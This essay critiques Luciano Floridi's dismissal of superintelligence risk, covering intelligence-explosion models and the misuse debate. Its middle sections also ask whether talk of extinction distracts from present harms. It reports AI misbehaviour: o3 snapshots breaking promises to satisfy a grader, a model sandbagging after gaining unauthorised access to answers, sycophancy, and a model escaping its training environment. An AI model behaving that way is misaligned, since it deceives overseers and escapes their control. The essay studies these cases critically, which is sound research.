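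One is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of transistors on a chip as it did in the early 1970s. The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the difficulty grows, which a simple model makes clear. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems and *R* the amount of research effort, and suppose that ability grows at the rate

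*g* = *kR* / *A*^β,

where *k* is a constant and β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. If AI does the research, then better AI means more effort, so let *R* grow in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(1−β). If β is 0.5, growth is twice as fast by the time ability has quadrupled, and it keeps accelerating. If β is 1.5, growth is half as fast by then, and the explosion fizzles out.

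Neither Thorstad's chip example nor METR's estimate shows which of these cases holds. The chip example shows that β is above zero, but transistor density kept growing exponentially for decades because the number of researchers grew too. Many values of β are compatible with the single doubling of pace that METR estimates.

Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, making the other half ten times as fast cuts the total time by 45%, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. Kaplan's remark about the importance of computing power fits this argument, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments however clever their assistants are. The objection would be weaker if AI also found ways to learn more from fewer experiments.

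Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear growth in performance, with chess as an example. This seems to me his weakest point, because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. On the Elo scale used in chess, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points in each of three decades has improved linearly in points, but its odds against the original version are now a thousand to one. The right measure depends on what one wants to know.

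Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion, but fewer to doubt steady progress past the human level. His objections do little to weaken Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't require an explosion, though slower progress would give people more time to respond.

Views on timing still differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. Erdil counts as cautious in this group, but an estimate only fourteen years away is still very far from Floridi's "not now, not never".

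### Floridi's response to the mathematics

Floridi's position has hardly changed. In his ISSNAF interview, published in September 2026, he already put advanced mathematics among the things AI does without understanding. In an El País interview, published in Portuguese on 3 December as *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (Garcia, 2026), he calls the change AI represents "surprising" but insists that people should not call it intelligence. He describes the theory of an AI apocalypse as a sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. But he also told Italpress in November that AI is an extremely powerful tool and that people ought to have a "good fear" of it (*IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati*, 2026).

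This is consistent with his 2022 expectation that machines would do more and more tasks, including some that people can't do. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a striking example. We also can't tell from a correct proof whether its author understood it. Computers have verified all 17 million lines of the proof, which TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls unreadable to humans. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why, so nobody can say that verification requires understanding.

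Sutherland said of the same proof that perhaps its most important step was "building a machine that can think". Sutherland and Floridi could agree on every line of the proof and still define thinking differently. The machine thinks if thinking means finding a correct answer among an enormous number of possibilities, but if thinking means consciously grasping what the answer is about, the proof doesn't show whether it does. Only under the second definition does the proof leave Floridi's thesis of agency without intelligence unchallenged.

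Floridi (2023) wrote that language models neither reason nor understand and are not a step towards any science-fiction AI. One of his examples of science-fiction AI is Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, who talks fluently, organises the hero's correspondence and falls in love. Language models were a step towards talking fluently and organising correspondence, though they may not be a step towards falling in love.

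The same distinction applies to his argument that we have no idea how to begin building true AI. We still have no idea how to build a machine that loves anyone, or how we would know if we had. But developers do have a procedure for building a machine that outperforms people, which is to train a network on text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. They can't explain in detail why the result works, but they know a lot about how to make it work better. This is close to what Chalmers called an extendible method in 2010, when nobody had one that could be taken nearly as far.

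Floridi's comparison with Russell's teapot holds only if nothing in computer science makes superintelligence plausible. There is now plenty of evidence that superintelligence is plausible in Bostrom's sense, which is about performance. That evidence doesn't show that such a machine will arrive by 2029, or by 2040. But if Erdil's median is right, machines will do all the work that people now do, and Floridi will still be able to argue that none of them is intelligent.

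## Whether the danger lies only in human misuse

Software that can prove theorems can often break into other people's computers too. As such abilities grow, it matters more who or what might use them to do harm. In the 2015 article that introduced "H.A.L.", Floridi concludes that humanity at large, not technology, is the problem and will remain so for the foreseeable future.

### Humanity at large

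In Floridi's view, machines act without understanding and so have no purposes of their own. If he is right, any purpose behind a harm must belong to a person, and the danger lies in what he calls misuse, overuse and underuse. A criminal who writes fraudulent emails with a language model misuses it. A hospital overuses a diagnostic program if its doctors stop checking the results, and underuses it if they ignore it even though it finds tumours they miss.

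Floridi told ISSNAF that people can delegate a task but not the responsibility for it, and he insisted that he meant "cannot" and not "may not". He thinks handing responsibility to a machine is impossible, not just forbidden, because a system that understands nothing can't answer for what it does. The people who designed, bought and deployed it have to answer instead, even when it is hard to say which of them should.

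Some famous cases fit this view. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and limited pollution properly only during the test. The software did what the company's engineers intended, so the fault was entirely human. Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, that any stranger could teach, and some strangers chose to teach it hatred. Floridi introduces Tay's story by remarking that the trouble is "always human stupidity or evil nature".

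On his view, companies also cannot excuse themselves by blaming their AI systems. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger false information about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the passenger. Accepting it would have given companies a reason to use chatbots to avoid liability for what they tell customers.

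### Behaviour that nobody wanted

The Air Canada case is good evidence for Floridi on responsibility but less helpful to him on misuse. He could call it overuse, since the airline trusted its chatbot with questions it couldn't reliably answer. But the airline didn't want the chatbot to invent a refund policy, and neither did the passenger or the software's makers.

The agent that closed support tickets unsolved was an invented example, but training has also produced behaviour that neither designer nor user wanted in real systems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was supposed to make the model more helpful. According to The Nuanced Perspective's *Reinforcement Learning 101*, the update had instead made the model flatter people and agree with their mistakes, because the training process could not distinguish agreeable answers from helpful ones. AI risk researchers think that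 training can produce much worse unwanted behaviour than this.

A wrong lesson can also stay hidden until circumstances change. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. The agent seemed to have learned to collect coins. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right end.

### An experiment on reward-seeking

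A language model might learn a more general version of this, which is to work out and supply whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its attempts in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

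The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model took to be true about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models responded, so the copies had no example to imitate.

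Both copies then faced a programming job in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task. The researchers did this with two snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training. The copies broke their promise in the following share of attempts:

| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
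|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the odds of a broken promise (*p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability) were about 68 times as high in the left-hand column as in the right, up from about twice as high earlier. A model that followed its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, because leadership preferred honesty in the left-hand column.

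The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents didn't create its dishonesty. But most of that dishonesty went away once the model treated honesty as what the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another party because, in preliminary trials, their documents described only one party's preference and the models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model that obeyed the grader might then have been trying to please its users. They also checked the revised method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

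A similar trend appeared in harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the o3 run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and leadership. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties. In a separate model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

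The study has limits. The snapshots are not products anyone can use, and OpenAI had not yet given them safety training. All the tasks involved programming, and the trend comes from only one training run. The researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party.

But similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". No engineer wrote this deception, unlike the software that Volkswagen's engineers wrote to deceive inspectors.

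Floridi can reply that none of this amounts to a purpose. The definition of reward-seeking is compatible with that reply, since it requires only that a model represent its grader and that its behaviour depend on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. The model need not feel anything or see the point of pleasing anyone. But the broken promises happened, and no user had asked for them. So even if Floridi is right that machines lack purposes, it doesn't follow that all the danger comes from people's purposes.

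### Why training might spread it

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers an account of how a trait can spread in training although nobody rewards it. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, so *z̄* is the share of attempts that show it. Training gives each attempt a weight *w*, and *w̄* is the average weight. The trait spreads if it tends to accompany success, whether or not it helps cause that success.

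Suppose an agent's more thorough attempts succeed more often but also tend to open private files unrelated to the task. Half of all attempts open such files, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If training repeats each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the covariance between that rate and opening private files is 0.05, and the average success rate is 0.5. The share of attempts that open private files therefore rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches about 98% after ten rounds, even though nobody rewarded the agent for opening private files.

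The paper tests the idea on a very simple simulated system. A trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it accompanied better actions and less common when it accompanied worse ones. It could not spread if no attempt showed it initially. This is mildly reassuring, because it means training of this kind amplifies tendencies a model already has, however faint.

On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, since nearly every training task has a grader.

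A toy calculation shows why variety in tasks could matter. Suppose a model's tendency to use a narrow trick starts at 1/100, its tendency to seek reward starts at one in a million, and each tendency doubles in every round in which the strategy works. After 20 rounds on one kind of task where both strategies work, both tendencies have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 10,000 times as strong. If the 20 rounds are instead split evenly among ten kinds of task and the trick works on only one, its tendency doubles twice and reaches 4/100. Reward-seeking works on all ten, so its tendency doubles 20 times and reaches about 1, roughly 26 times that of the trick.

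*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, makes the same prediction and finds that with enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare. These predictions come from simplified mathematics. The o3 results are consistent with them but don't test them, because Højmark and colleagues did not compare more and less varied training. If the predictions hold, developers have a problem, because varied training is also how they make models broadly useful.

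### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice interrupted its work over concerns of this sort. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Sam Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also announced monitoring that would help it understand "what the model's actual goals are", according to Fortune (2026). If the monitoring tools raise an alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they must pause the training run.

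On 20 September a research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch had also failed. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) describes how the company later ended all internet access during frontier training. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that a central system could now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

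There was no customer to misuse the model in September. Floridi could fairly point out that people had built an environment with a gap in it and a switch that didn't work. But they had built it because they could not be sure what the model would do. Still, the incident does not show that the model had a lasting desire to escape. A system may look for internet access only because it would help with the task.

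Floridi might also suspect a publicity motive, since a company can benefit from making its products sound powerful, but a pause is an expensive way to do this. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring requires 20% extra computing during development. It also reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models accessed real organisations during evaluations.

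Some evidence, however, suggests that developers may be able to reduce unintended behaviour. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. According to Axios, Anthropic says that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. But a reward-seeking model could also do well on alignment tests, because it would try to satisfy the graders.

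### What better hacking changes

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one of the institute's small, weakly defended networks. The institute cautioned that such networks are easier targets than real ones.

By December the institute had reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models compromised its hardest network without help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were at work, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, but this is still a great advance in eight months. The security company Irregular found a smaller but still large improvement on real software and hardware.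 Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

These results support Floridi's fear of misuse. A break-in that once required a skilled team might soon cost a criminal a few hundred dollars, if the criminal can get past the safeguards. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be

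1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious activity, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The same results support the rival claim, because a model that can break into a network may also be able to escape from one. Hacking is among the abilities that Carlsmith's argument requires. A bad habit that would be a nuisance in a model without this skill could do serious damage in GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the institute's testers had told the models to attack, so the results don't show what the models would do unasked.

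### Responsibility without intention

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we distinguish responsibility for a harm from its cause. A company that sells an exploding kettle is responsible for the injuries even though it meant the kettle to boil water. Similarly, OpenAI can be fully responsible for a model that does something its staff tried to prevent.

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Floridi himself proposes that everyone who contributes causally to a harm through a network of people and programs should by default bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended. This rule would be unnecessary if every harm came from somebody's bad intention.

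In a 2004 paper, he and Jeff Sanders went further, arguing that an artificial agent can be the source of an evil without being responsible for it. People could respond by modifying the agent, moving it to a disconnected part of cyberspace, or deleting it. OpenAI did something very like moving it to a disconnected part of cyberspace when it cut off its models in training from the internet. The H.A.L. slogan obscures this earlier and better account, in which people bear the responsibility but the fault may still be in the machine.

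Disagreement remains over what "misuse" means. If it means using a tool carelessly or for a bad purpose, the broken promises in the o3 experiment were not misuse, and Floridi's list of risks is incomplete. He could broaden the word to include training a system that one cannot control. But then building an uncontrollable superintelligence would be the worst misuse, and the claim that the danger lies only in human misuse would be no reason to dismiss Bostrom's fears.

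Assigning responsibility also doesn't by itself prevent harm. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. A company that cared only about its own losses would take far too much risk. The problem is worse for human extinction, because no one would survive to hold the company liable.

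### Advice to developers and regulators

A developer who followed Floridi would concentrate on the people around the system by refusing dangerous requests, watching for abuse, telling customers what the system can't do, and naming someone responsible for each decision. A regulator would forbid harmful uses and decide in advance who is liable when things go wrong. Floridi also wants the law and the economy to share the benefits of automation, and to protect people's freedom from systems that predict and influence their behaviour.

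AI risk researchers would keep nearly all of this and add steps that apply before there are any users. Developers should contain a model while they train it, investigate whether it behaves well and why, and stop if they can't explain what they see. Regulators should base their rules on what a model can do, and apply them inside the company too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and EU law in mind, mostly covers released models but in some cases extends to internal models that might get around oversight. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety rules based on capability. A large company may find such rules easier to meet than its smaller rivals, which is a reason to read the details carefully but not to reject the idea.

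How much vetting customers helps depends on whether misuse is the only danger. If it is, a powerful model is safe in the hands of honest and competent people. If training can go wrong in the way the o3 results suggest, their honesty doesn't help much, because they may not know that the model has cheated. A model that always did exactly what its user wanted would remove much of the danger of unintended behaviour, but it would be ideal for a criminal. Developers therefore can't assume that preventing misuse also prevents unintended behaviour, or the reverse.

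The two views also differ on whether to slow AI down. In September 2026 Floridi told the Argentine newspaper Perfil that people should not try to hold AI back but should adopt it intelligently and critically. This is sensible advice if the problem is how people use a tool, since a delay would postpone the benefits without making anyone wiser. It is less convincing if developers don't know what they have built and need time to find out. Floridi could accept an eleven-day pause to investigate, much as he might accept a carmaker stopping production to look for a fault. But he would presumably want the carmaker to find the fault before restarting production, and nobody yet knows how long that would take with AI.

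## Whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms

Time that researchers spend on containing future models is time they can't spend on harms that AI does now. Floridi thinks that even talking about superintelligence has a cost of this kind. His distraction argument can mean at least four things:

- People have limited attention, so the more they worry about extinction, the less they worry about bias or surveillance.
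- Research money and lawmakers' time are limited, and existential risk takes a share that present harms need.
- AI companies benefit from fear of superintelligence and encourage it for that reason.
- It is wrong to speculate about Hollywood catastrophes while billions of people lack clean water.

Any of these four claims could be true without the others. The claim about clean water is moral, so no survey could refute it, while the other three depend on evidence. All four would be stronger if superintelligence were as implausible as Floridi thinks, because attention to an imaginary danger is wasted.

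### Floridi's list of real challenges

Floridi used to find singularitarians merely funny, like people who wear tinfoil hats. By 2015 he thought them "irresponsibly distracting", partly because Gates, Hawking and Musk had turned what he saw as a joke into a real concern. He called the fear of superintelligence a rich-world preoccupation that makes people forget evils such as environmental disasters, financial crises, terrorism, famine, poverty and ignorance.

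In 2022 Floridi ended his article with five challenges for AI, which he considers equally important:

1. Make AI environmentally friendly, and use it against evils such as disease, war and poverty.
2. Make it human-friendly, so that it always treats people as ends and never merely as means.
3. Make its stupidity work for human intelligence. AI will destroy some jobs and create others, and everyone should share the benefits while society bears the costs.
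4. Make its power to predict behaviour work for freedom, so that advertising, nudging and policing don't undermine human dignity.
5. Make it make us more human, which he explains only by warning against misuse, overuse and underuse.

These are aims more than problems, and the fifth offers legislators little guidance. His other lists are more specific. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2024) names accountability, transparency, bias and privacy. In November 2026 he told Italpress that the real fears are about data, environmental impact and who controls what.

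He is also sceptical of some present-day fears. In the September 2026 interview with ISSNAF, he says that warnings of a jobs apocalypse have an "abysmal record". Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs, roughly 10% of its office staff and under 2% of its whole workforce. It at first attributed the cuts mainly to AI, but later said that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of them.

In the same interview, Floridi describes enthusiasm and catastrophism as allies. Enthusiasts promise that AI will cure everything and catastrophists say it may kill everyone, but both assume that it is an intelligence on its way to surpassing us. He says their predictions drew attention away from the real risks, which are "concrete and dull".

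### Public attention

Dull risks are likely to get less attention than vivid ones. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that thought experiments about superintelligence make vivid stories that are very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

The best test of whether such stories reduce concern about present harms comes from two political scientists in Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 participants, recruited between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing the results.

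Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

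The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a scale of 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The changes were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
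| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a value below 0.05 statistically significant. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if none were true, they would expect three or four to pass an unadjusted test by chance.

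Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction argument predicts, though only one of the six is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance and should be taken seriously. The drop did not recur in Study 3, which tested for it again with a larger sample. Study 3's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2. However, Study 3 included no Britons, so a drop among British readers remains possible.

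A more general limitation is that the experiments did not make anyone choose which risks to attend to. Participants could give every risk a 10. The control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that prints a story about extinction may leave out one about bias. The results therefore show that adding a frightening story to someone's reading does little or nothing to reduce their other worries. They do not show what happens when that story replaces another, how a ministry divides its budget, or which bills a parliament finds time for. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

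The distraction argument is probably false as a claim about what individuals worry about. Even after reading about existential risks from AI, Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

### Research money and policy time

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed it. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of the hostile responses. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wanted time and attention to go to privacy, bias, and environmental and social effects, because these are "actually happening". The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed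 out that research funding and attention are limited.

Research money is limited, but spending some of it on existential risk doesn't necessarily leave less for present harms. Present harms receive more if fear of extinction increases total funding by more than the amount spent on existential risk. For example, if a government spends $100 million a year on research into present harms, and fear of extinction persuades it to raise the total to $150 million, with $40 million going to existential risk, then present harms receive $110 million. If existential risk received $60 million instead, present harms would receive $90 million.

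Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives who advocate self-regulation dominate the policy debate, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

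Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady, and that organisations working on it were still receiving funding. This evidence is useful but limited, because it covers a short period and a steady budget might have grown if nobody had been talking about extinction.

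One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. This is a reason to check their argument carefully, though they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritise removing prejudice from training data, while someone worried about existential risk might think this would achieve nothing.

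Floridi's own experience of policymaking counts against him. By his account, the European Commission's expert group spent its time on present harms. It began work in 2018, several years after Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings, which had evidently not distracted it. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, mentioned the risk of extinction in a 2023 speech, but that risk did not appear in the AI Act, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) noted with relief. The final Act does put extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, alongside its rules on present harms.

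Swoboda and colleagues cite bills in California and President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that politicians had not forgotten present harms. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because he said its focus on the largest models overlooked dangers from smaller ones. He signed a narrower law on the largest models the following year. Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date, but it was not motivated by fear of superintelligence.

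Floridi's best example is Britain, where the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords inquiry later called such fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords added that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias. It thereby clearly set aside a present harm in favour of risks it considered more serious. But those risks included crime and cyber attacks, which are on the Lords' list of immediate issues, so bias was not set aside for superintelligence alone.

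Measures on both present harms and existential risk moved forward in early December 2026. An EU ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The next day, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

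The amendment that introduced the EU ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay is a setback for people who worry about algorithmic bias. But the EU presented the amendment as a way to simplify its rules, and a wish to lighten the burden on business explains the delay better than fear of extinction does.

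The policy record therefore gives little support to the claim that talk of existential risk crowds out attention to present harms on a large scale. It does not rule out smaller losses, which would be hard to detect without many years of budget figures and a good estimate of what governments would otherwise have spent.

### Companies' interest in fear

Floridi makes this charge most harshly in his late 2026 El País interview, where he attributes the theory of an AI apocalypse partly to propaganda and greed. In his 2015 and 2022 articles, he suggested more mildly that big money easily confuses people and that the media exploit extraordinary claims for marketing.

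Several critics of the 2023 statement went further. Emily Bender said that people who warn of extinction use "ridiculous distraction tactics" and ignore the longstanding work of AI's critics. Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who praise AI's potential one day and warn of its dangers the next, and who often invest heavily in it. An editorial in *Nature* argued that the doomsday story fuels a race between nations, encourages investment in AI companies and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

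The critics disagree about what the companies want. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its signatories wanted to build regulatory institutions that would protect their position. In *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, Diéguez (2026) says almost the opposite, that the elite who control AI stir up fear of an apocalypse so they can act without regulation. Different companies might want different things, or the same company might want weak rules that it helped write. But if wanting more regulation and wanting less both count as evidence of a plot, the charge is as hard to refute as the beliefs Floridi calls dogmas.

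Swoboda and colleagues reply that many academics and other people with no stake in AI companies also signed the statement. They add that industries with something to hide, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks of their products. Frightening the public would be a dangerous strategy for an AI company, because it would probably lead to more regulation. This reply is good but not decisive, because a company that says its software might outwit humanity is also telling investors how powerful the software is. Tobacco companies get no similar benefit from saying that cigarettes are deadly.

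Companies can also have a financial interest in focusing attention on present harms. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was building large models, so it could benefit if regulators ignored what such models might do later. If a commercial motive discredits warnings about existential risk, it discredits Clegg's argument too, so it is better to judge both on their evidence.

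The White House agreement does fit part of the critics' story. It puts into practice an accord that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. Sætra and Danaher explain that a company might like such an arrangement because it can avoid tighter rules by looking responsible and doing nothing risky enough to provoke the government. Whether the agreement substitutes for law will depend on how independent the auditors are and what happens when they find a problem.

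AI companies have reasons to encourage fear of existential risk, and some may well act on them. This justifies suspicion of the policies they prefer, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Good and Turing worried about it long before any AI companies could profit from the fear.

### Clean water

In 2022 Floridi called it "immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios" when so many people lack basic necessities. He cited a 2019 report by UNICEF and the World Health Organization, which found that 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water, 4.2 billion had no safely managed sanitation and 3 billion lacked basic handwashing facilities.

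These figures are terrible, but an argument from them against worrying about superintelligence would also apply to studying the philosophy of information or bias in hiring software. Floridi presumably doesn't think his own work is immoral, so he needs to show that worrying about superintelligence is a worse use of time than the many other things people do instead of helping children get clean water. His reason is that superintelligence won't happen, so the moral argument depends almost entirely on the argument from implausibility.

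At $200,000 each, the hundred researchers Chalmers asked for would cost $20 million a year, or less than one cent for each person without safe water. A field fifty times as large would cost about 45 cents per person. This money could still do some good, but spending it on AI risk isn't why billions of people lack clean water, and there is no guarantee that anyone would spend it on water if AI risk researchers gave it up.

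Floridi also says that the COVID-19 pandemic has reminded "doomsayers" of what real problems look like. The example is awkward for him, because a pandemic was a speculative danger in 2018. Specialists preparing for one that year could have faced the same complaint about people without water, and they would have been wrong to stop.

A stronger form of the objection is about whose fears count. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes an earlier charge that wealthy people in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It points to Kenya, where disinformation was doing damage before language models arrived. The complaint about who sets priorities is fair, but it does not show that existential risk concerns only rich countries, because extinction would kill Kenyans too. The article also says that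 the usual focus on immediate harms fails to capture what AI may do to the global South, a criticism that applies to lists drawn up in Brussels as much as to Bostrom's.

### Whether the two concerns have to compete

Some writers reject the choice between present harms and existential risk. In 2019 Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that dealing with serious harms of either kind requires oversight of how companies design, train, deploy and later adjust their models. It adds that many of the rules needed for present harms are first steps towards regulating more advanced systems.

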